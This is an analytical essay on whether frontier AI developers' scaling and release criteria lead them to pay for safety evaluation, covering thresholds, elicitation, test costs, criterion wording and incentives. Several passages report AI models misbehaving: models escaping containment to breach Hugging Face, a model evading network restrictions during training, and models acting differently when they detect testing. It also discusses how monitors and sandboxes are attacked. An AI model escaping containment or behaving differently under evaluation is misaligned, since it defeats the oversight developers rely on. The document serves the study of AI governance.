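# Whether fixed scaling and release criteria make AI developers pay for safety evaluation

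## What is evaluated, what it costs and why developers may underpay for it

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a handful of other companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make each generation more capable, a process called scaling, chiefly by training with more computing power or better methods. Some of the resulting abilities are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in software can help both those who defend a network and those who attack it. Since 2023, some developers have therefore set criteria, which are conditions stated in advance that must hold before they train a model further, use it inside the company or release it. A developer publishes its criteria, along with the related tests and responses, in a document called a frontier safety framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier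 AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model). A threshold is of little use unless someone checks whether a model has reached it. Safety evaluation provides this check by testing whether a model has the ability or tendency to cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards work. It takes money and time, and a developer can nearly always do less of it.

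### Three decisions

A criterion can govern whether a company starts or continues training a model, lets its own staff and systems use it, or releases it to the public. Developers treat these decisions differently. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, and the two groups of companies only partly overlap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, while a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

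The earlier decisions matter because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, has argued that release is no longer the barrier that matters for harm, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators now want outside testing during training.

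Testing is simpler before release than before a training run, because the model is finished and testers can give it the tools and instructions that its users will have. Before a training run, the model to be judged may not exist yet. The developer can test the previous model, or train a smaller one by the same methods, and estimate from the results what the larger one will do. Once the run has begun, the developer can test intermediate versions and stop if a result is alarming. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour) while it trained and tested at smaller scale, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

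Evidence of this sort is a forecast, and forecasts for particular abilities may be unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, even while average scores climb. A smooth trend in the average may therefore be little help in predicting the one skill that a threshold covers.

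### What evaluators test

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do a harmful thing if somebody wanted it to. AISI tests models on cyber attack, on chemistry and biology, and on autonomous work that includes simplified forms of self-replication. Such tests vary widely in difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise conditional safety commitments, separates cheap tests, such as written questions about biological weapons, from "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. His example of a limit eval, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), is a trial in which a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that fails the written questions is probably far from the threshold, and the developer can stop testing there. Once models pass the cheap tests, only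 the expensive ones are informative.

Tests of conduct check whether a model cheats at a task, deceives its operators or tries to leave its contained environment when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report by an international panel of experts, notes that some models can distinguish evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good conduct in a test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

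To test safeguards, testers try to get past a model's filters with prompts, hide harmful activity from its monitors or break out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which it runs. OpenAI has teams of its own strongest models try to escape from its training systems. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the case for releasing it depends mostly on its safeguards, and so on how hard somebody has tried to defeat them.

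A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because it was not given a proper chance to show it, and this uncertainty directly affects spending on tests. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still have dangerous knowledge that a cleverly worded prompt can bring out months later. Better tools, better prompts or further training can also raise performance considerably. METR therefore describes elicitation, the deliberate effort to draw out a model's full abilities, as necessary to avoid understating them. Careful testers train the refusals away, supply tools and allow the model plenty of computation.

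AISI has measured how much a model's token budget affects its test results. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Researchers gave models different budgets and estimated the longest cyber task, measured in skilled human working time, that each could complete 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to fourteen. No model that AISI tried could complete one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. Larger budgets do not always help, and on a set of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The effect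 seems strongest where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking.

If a developer spends too little on a capability test, the score will be too low rather than too high, and a low score allows the work to go ahead.

### What evaluation costs

Computing power is the cost that grows most visibly. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time the task would take a person: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. More capable models need longer tasks to find their limits, so a thorough test costs more with each generation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a modelling paper, treats safety research, capability research and serving paying customers as competing uses of the same hardware. It starts with a developer that devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research,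 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Those shares are assumptions, but whatever the true split, computing power used for safety is unavailable for the other two.

Designing tests for dangerous abilities also takes specialists who understand both the models and the relevant field, such as virology or network intrusion, and developers bring in outside experts to check their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such audits, with the cost rising at each level because auditors verify more of the developer's claims themselves. Developers do not always pay for this labour. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them.

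Trials with human participants are even slower. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how far people get on a task with and without a model's help, so they must recruit and supervise volunteers, sometimes over long periods. Anthropic used such trials with novices when it assessed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological risk.

No developer appears to publish the cost of evaluating a single model for safety, so the available figures come from related work. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and a single pass of one frontier model through one benchmark can cost $2,829. These runs tested general ability and did not include the specialist elicitation that a dangerous-capability test needs, so their cost is probably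 a poor guide to the full price of such a test. Materials can cost more than computation. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a realistic cyber test would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running any models.

The one clear figure for how long an evaluation takes comes from METR, which reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks of one person's time is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, which suggests that it can easily afford some useful evaluation.

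Delay may well cost more than everything else, since an idle training run or a postponed release forgoes revenue and lets competitors catch up. The documented delays of 2026 involved security repairs as well as testing, so they indicate only the rough scale. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training got round its network restrictions, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

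### Why a developer may spend too little

Much of the harm that safety evaluation could prevent would fall on people who have no stake in the developer. Karnofsky looks for thresholds at abilities that carry a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluation costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It saves society $10 million on average, so it is worth running. But a developer that would lose at most $1 billion from the catastrophe, through lawsuits, lost customers or bankruptcy, saves only $1 million on average, and would not run the evaluation if it counted only its own losses. This gap appears whenever the developer bears only part of the loss.

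Developers do have selfish reasons to evaluate. Testing can catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, and it can win over cautious customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes both points but adds that, without outside verification, a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one for less money, so the market may not reward the careful one.

Competition makes the problem worse, because rivals can move ahead while a developer is testing. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports its call for common standards so that developers that put safety first do not lose ground. InfoCom adds that OpenAI decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the disadvantage,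 since it is asking for rules that would bind its competitors, and it has not published a figure for it. Testers' accounts also reflect the pressure. Some told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that outside evaluators often have too little access, information and time for rigorous work. Evaluators would naturally like more of all three, but both sources report that time is short.

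Finally, a bad result obliges the developer to act. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber attack, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that such monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run whatever it covers, and that many workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. A developer that foresees such consequences has a motive not to evaluate its models too thoroughly. This motive is not always decisive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that additional evaluations led the company to confirm the Critical designation, which brought requirements for stronger safeguards.

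A criterion can strengthen or weaken that motive, depending on where the burden of proof lies. A developer that has promised to stop when a test reveals a dangerous ability can avoid stopping by not testing, whereas one that has promised to wait until tests have ruled the ability out delays its own work if it skips them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* leans toward the stricter form, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Even then, a weak test might be enough unless the criterion also specifies how hard the testers must try.

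People disagree about whether public, predictable scaling and release criteria lead developers to spend more on costly safety evaluation. Some think they do, because a company that cannot proceed without evidence will pay for it. Others expect more from public goals and regular published reports than from hard promises, which a company may abandon when they become expensive. Still others argue that criteria work only if they bind every developer, since a company that waits alone falls behind those that continue. Some critics think conditional criteria are the wrong approach altogether, because they let scaling continue by default until a test reveals a problem.

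## How a scaling or release criterion is written

The wording of a criterion largely determines how much evaluation a developer needs to meet it. Anthropic (2023) published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, promising to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. For ASL-3, Anthropic listed the abilities that would place a model at that level, the security required before training it, and the further measures required before anyone used it. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards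 Y must be in place before work proceeds.

### The threshold and the test that counts

A threshold can be a description or a score, and Anthropic's 2023 policy used both. A model reached ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. It reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded half the time on a listed set of tasks. A description refers directly to the harm people want to prevent, but somebody has to judge what counts as substantial. Anyone with the results can check whether a model reached a given score, though the score is only as informative as the tasks it is based on.

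The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines written descriptions with test scores. Its Critical threshold for cyber attack covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI looks for this ability with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the level described. When a model scores above one of these thresholds, an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the score with other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. The panel's judgement protects against a faulty test, but it also means that an outsider who sees a score above the threshold cannot conclude that the criterion now applies.

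A threshold also needs a baseline, because a model adds danger only if it lets people do more harm than they could without it. Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models so that developers could not use one dangerous release to justify the next. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as the industry's models improve.

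The developer must also decide which version of the model to test. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if further training or better tools, costing less than 1 percent of the original training, could bring out the dangerous ability. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, that covers modifications costing less than $1 million. Anthropic did not promise to spend that much on each test, but a tester who spends far less can hardly rule out everything the definition covers. OpenAI's framework calls for thorough elicitation and treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

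A criterion can specify in advance how to treat ambiguous results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Better evaluation could therefore spare the company the cost of stronger safeguards, although a company might instead adopt the safeguards without trying to show that they were unnecessary. For automated AI research, the same version gave Anthropic a less expensive way to rule out the dangerous level, which was to show that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

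### Timing and margin

A model can gain a dangerous ability between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as extra computing power. It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

To allow for growth between tests, Anthropic set its warning tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning and the danger. Suppose a model would first trigger the warning at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. In the worst case, the developer tests it at 99 units, finds nothing and tests again at 396. The warning then goes off, and effective compute can still grow by about half before the model is dangerous. Training can continue during testing, so a slow, careful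 evaluation delays training less.

More frequent tests leave more room for growth. The first version of OpenAI's framework called for tests at least at every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. With the same sixfold margin, the second test in the example would come at 198 units and leave room for threefold growth, but the developer would run twice as many rounds of tests.

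The weak point is that nobody can be sure how much a sixfold increase in compute adds to a model's skill in, for example, virology. An ability that appears suddenly could use up the whole margin between two tests. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that no team of testers will get as much out of a model as the internet's users will after release, so developers should set thresholds on the assumption that others can go beyond what the testers managed.

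A developer can also tie tests to events. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend the frontier, and significant changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Testing then happens when people's exposure to the model changes. These tests can come too late for a model that is dangerous while still in training, and OpenAI promises an earlier test only if its own forecasts justify one.

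### Safeguards and consequences

A criterion can list the required safeguards or specify the result they must achieve. Anthropic did both for ASL-3 in 2023. One listed safeguard was to keep records of users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. The required result was that world-class experts attacking the finished product should fail to obtain information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. A list is easy to budget for and check, but a listed safeguard such as a filter can be in place and still not work. If the criterion requires a result, the developer has to evaluate whether the safeguards achieve it.

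Developers may not know which safeguards will suffice for models well beyond the current ones. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Deferring the standard avoids guesswork about models that nobody has seen. But the developer may end up writing it when it already has the model and wants to continue, which would make it harder to set a demanding standard.

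Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do after a warning. If the next level's safeguards were ready, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would build a new one and revise the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights at once and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

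The 2025 version was more flexible. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. A developer is more likely to carry out a mild consequence than a drastic one, and it may look for reasons why a test does not count if the result would force a halt. But the word "acceptable" gives the company wide discretion.

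OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 leave less to discretion. Help Net Security reports that an alert that probably shows a model violating a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the rule sets a time limit and a default action, an auditor can tell afterwards whether staff followed it.

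### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company itself decides whether a model may proceed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "alert thresholds" as early warnings, and a model that reaches one must have a response plan. According to the framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan. The words "such as" leave it unclear which council's refusal would block a release. Insiders understand the model and can decide quickly, but they work for a company that gains by proceeding.

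Staff, the public and outside evaluators can all check the decision to scale or release a model. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was to report any deficiencies to the board every quarter. OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests for major releases, with its reasons for releasing, though it may redact them. Publication lets many people look for weak testing, but Anthropic planned to publish its results after release, when critics could no longer prevent a mistake.

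Outside evaluators can object earlier if they get access in time. Under its framework, OpenAI brings them in when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available, so the company controls whether anyone outside evaluates the model. METR compared three frameworks and found that all three stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

### Revisions and escape clauses

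Developers need a way to change their criteria because tests go out of date. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, before approving a change, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Publication lets outsiders see when a company revises its criteria for convenience, but it doesn't prevent the revision, and Anthropic rewrote the policy extensively in 2026. A long notice period or a rule that changes never apply to a model already in testing would offer more protection, but either would also keep a faulty test in force for longer.

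An escape clause lets the developer relax its criterion without rewriting it. In its narrow 2023 clause, Anthropic said it could envisage substantially loosening its criterion if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

OpenAI's clause on rivals covers a more ordinary situation, in which another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information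 to support that claim. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of the changes, describes a rival releasing such a system, although the clause also covers development.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and in September it applied the framework's Critical threshold to its Astra model. OpenAI announced in August that it planned to update the framework, but it does not seem to have published a successor as of early December 2026.

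The argument for such a clause is that one developer's restraint protects few people once an equally dangerous and unguarded model is available elsewhere. The risk is that the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, though OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other, but a careless third company could pull both down to just above its own level. The clause exempts OpenAI from some safeguards but not from testing. It might still reduce spending on evaluation, since a developer has less to prove about weaker safeguards.

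### Outcomes, processes and inputs

Criteria also differ in what the developer promises. An outcome commitment rules out a result, such as the release of any model above a stated level of risk. A process commitment requires the developer to follow a procedure, such as a review before each stage. An input commitment fixes resources, such as a share of computing power, weeks of testing or access for outside evaluators, and is the only one of the three that funds evaluation directly.

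OpenAI's rule against releasing a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk is an outcome commitment. To apply it, OpenAI has to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI (2025) described a scorecard that rated each risk before and after safety measures. A developer will probably meet such a commitment by buying whatever most cheaply lowers the risk or makes it look low, which may be filters or security instead of tests. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that stricter security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", along with substantial engineering work. An outcome commitment makes a developer spend a lot on evaluation only if the developer has to convince somebody who is hard to satisfy.

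A process commitment makes a developer pay for only as much evaluation as the procedure requires. OpenAI's staff must submit a report on the capabilities of every covered model to the Safety Advisory Group before release, so they have to do some testing, but a thin report is enough if the group accepts it. Loose wording weakens the obligation further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to address legal requirements in California and the EU, states in one sentence that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer could skip any particular assessment without violating that sentence.

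Input commitments are easier to verify, but the amounts can be small. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected expert attacks on an ASL-3 model to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. If experts charged $500 an hour, 100 hours would cost $50,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. A developer can also fill the hours with easy tests. An input commitment therefore guarantees some minimum spending but does little to ensure the quality of the evaluation.

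A promise of access needs exact terms as well. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four firms will receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI will supply the tools and computing power for the tests, and that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. That is about 24 person-months of work, a substantial amount of evaluation by current standards.

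Critics nevertheless consider the pledge unfulfilled. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The access does seem to fall short of an employee's. But Altman did not specify which systems, which staff or how many weeks, so nobody can point to a specific term that OpenAI has broken.

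### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

During 2026 OpenAI moved towards asking for an argument at each stage as well as a test result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as release. A test suite covers the dangers its designers thought of, whereas a developer writing a safety case must explain why the evidence as a whole is sufficient. That could call for more evaluation, because every gap in the argument is a reason to run another test. It could also reward persuasive writing if the reviewers are lenient.

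OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its September guidelines and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Within that scope they are fairly concrete. OpenAI recommends that developers measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the level of recognition at which further work is blocked. Developers should also attack their own training sandboxes, as OpenAI already does, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and build alerts that pause a run automatically. Several of these measures would require ongoing evaluation during training.

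According to OpenAI's November account, the company relies mainly on containment during research, and its training environments for frontier models have no connection to the live internet. Once staff begin to use a model, they can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, so OpenAI shifts its emphasis to testing the model's behavior and monitoring it closely. Before public release, protection against misuse also becomes important. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow releases, and that staff can now cut off the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

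A required review before each stage is a process commitment, and its effect on spending depends on how much evidence the reviewers demand. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI proposed industry-wide rules under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. The first check would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or how developers would pass.

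### Rewriting one promise

A company could keep the promise "we will test for biological risk before release" by asking a model ten written questions an hour before launch, then releasing it whatever the answers. The promise needs a commitment not to release the model unless it passes, and a definition of passing. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain biological weapons and deploy them. A company can measure this ability with an uplift trial, in which people attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model and others with only the internet.

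The word "significantly" has to be replaced with a number, and the choice of number affects the cost of the evaluation. Suppose the company may release the model if it raises the share of people who finish the tasks by less than 10 percentage points. A tiny trial could easily miss a larger effect, so the company should have to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is below 10 points. If a tenth of people finish both with and without the model, the upper end is about 15 points with 30 people per group and about 8 points with 100. The smaller trial doesn't meet the criterion even though the model gave no measured help, so the company has to pay for a larger one.

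Several loopholes remain. The company could test a version that refuses every request, choose tasks so hard that nobody finishes, or revise the rule after a bad result. It could also waste money on a large trial of a weak model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests for this reason. A version that closes these gaps might read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

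> We will test every new model, and every update to a released model, on the written biology test in Annex 1. If it scores 50 percent or more, we will not release it until an outside evaluator from the list in Annex 2 has published a result of "pass". The evaluator will have the final model for at least 40 working days, in a version that refuses fewer than 1 percent of test requests. The evaluator will recruit at least 200 people with a science degree and no training in microbiology, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Before the trial, the evaluator will deposit the tasks and scoring rules with a government testing body. The result is "pass" if at least 10 percent of the internet-only group finish the tasks and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's effect is below 10 percentage points. Any other result is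 "fail". Changes to this text take effect 90 days after publication and never apply to a model already in testing. Releases by other companies do not change this text.

Two outsiders with the evaluator's records would very probably agree on whether the company had kept this promise. The promise combines an outcome (no release without a pass), a process (an independent trial) and inputs (200 participants and 40 working days). Because the inputs are fixed, the company has to pay for evaluation whatever the result. The promise is also strict, since a model that fails stays unreleased even if good safeguards would make it safe. A company that wanted safeguards to count as a second way to qualify for release would have to define an equally exact test of them. The two outsiders might still disagree about whether the harmless tasks are a fair substitute for making a weapon, and rewording the promise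 can't settle that.

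## The view that fixed criteria make developers pay for evaluation

A company that made this promise would have to pay for a trial before selling its model. The first advocates of such criteria counted on this pressure. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's first policy, but Anthropic credits the group with originating the idea.

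METR thought that general promises of caution left too much undecided. To adopt a scaling policy with fixed criteria, a developer has to work out which dangerous abilities its present protections could not handle, what it would need to improve, and therefore which tests it most needs to run. Its next model then depends on making those improvements and running those tests. METR stressed that the policy does not replace good security or safety research, but "commits an AI developer to succeed at these protective measures" if the developer wants to keep scaling.

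METR's example was a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would promise to test for this ability. If a model had it, the developer would have to make sure no user could get such help and nobody could steal the weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it could not prevent the theft, it would have to stop developing models with that ability until its security improved. METR expected the same models to be very useful for medical research, so a developer with good protections would have a valuable product to sell.

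In 2023 Anthropic tied its promise on ASL-3 models to the results of red-teaming, in which expert testers attack the model. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which a company can keep regardless of the results. The company compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale, and said the design gave it an incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling".

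In February 2026, Anthropic called this mechanism an "internal forcing function". It had hoped the policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. In November 2023, its chief executive had advised companies to turn the policy's demands into product and research requirements, and to make clear that missing a safety deadline would delay training and shipping (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). Safety teams compete for staff and computing power with teams whose work brings in revenue, but once a launch depends on an evaluation, product managers also want the evaluation finished.

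Amodei said that several teams, including security and red-teaming, had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. Much of that hiring was for protection rather than testing. The advocates wrote mostly about safeguards, and they include evaluation because a developer must find out whether a model needs the safeguards and whether they work.

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, made a more direct argument about evaluation in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment gives test designers a definite question, which is whether a model is close to the dangerous ability. They can develop expensive tests that answer it well and cheaper ones that approximate those tests. In one experiment he describes, a human expert plays a future AI model and advises a group of novices over Slack, while a second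 group works without the expert. The results show where novices get stuck and when advice helps most, though they do not measure any existing model. Researchers can also turn the transcripts into automated tests. A company is more likely to pay for groundwork like this if it expects to need the tests for several generations of models.

### Agreement between people who disagree about the risk

Karnofsky and METR also made a political argument. People who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them late or never will not agree on whether to stop now, but they may agree on what to do if a model turns out to have such an ability.

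Suppose a company's next model is worth $500 million on release. One director thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another thinks the chance is 50 percent. They would vote differently on an immediate halt, but both could accept a rule that the company will withhold the model if it has this ability. The first director expects the rule to cost about $10 million in lost release value, plus the price of the test. The second expects a loss of $250 million and considers it justified. As Karnofsky noted, sceptics may expect such a commitment to involve little more than running evaluations. Testing is therefore the only part of the commitment that both directors expect the company to pay for.

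Karnofsky did not regard this bargain as ideal. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on improving general AI capabilities. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who think the risks are distant, manageable, or less important than staying ahead of other countries. People who agree that one condition would justify a pause can still believe that other conditions would too. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

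The bargain could raise the quality of testing as well as the amount. METR wanted evaluations that reliably give early warning of danger without constant false alarms. The sceptical director cares more about false alarms and the worried one about missed dangers. A more accurate test, which is usually more expensive, reduces both.

The directors' agreement may not survive a bad result. They agreed because their forecasts differed, and one of them will be wrong. If the model seems to have the ability, the sceptic faces a loss she did not expect and has a strong reason to question the test. She will often have grounds to do so, since Anthropic reported in 2026 that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. A good result may not satisfy the other director either, because, as Karnofsky conceded, it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous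 ability completely.

### When a test is worth its cost

None of these sources puts the incentive into a formula. The formula below is an illustration with invented figures. It assumes that a developer has finished a model and promised not to release it unless it passes a particular test.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of releasing the model now | $500 million |
| C | cost of running the test | $10 million |
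| D | cost of the delay while the test runs | $20 million |
| q | chance that the model passes | 0.8 |
| r | credibility, the chance that the developer keeps its promise when keeping it is costly | varies |
| b | private gain from what the test finds, such as a fault caught before customers meet it | $5 million |

If the developer skips the test, it can release the model only by breaking its promise. It does so with probability 1 − r, so on average it gets (1 − r)V.

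If the developer runs the test, the model passes with probability q and goes on sale. If the model fails, the developer can release it only by breaking the promise. On average, the developer gets qV + (1 − q)(1 − r)V + b − C − D.

Subtracting the first amount from the second leaves qrV + b − C − D. Testing therefore pays when

qrV + b > C + D.

The term qrV is the value that the test makes available. It includes r because a pass is worth something only where the developer would otherwise have held the model back.

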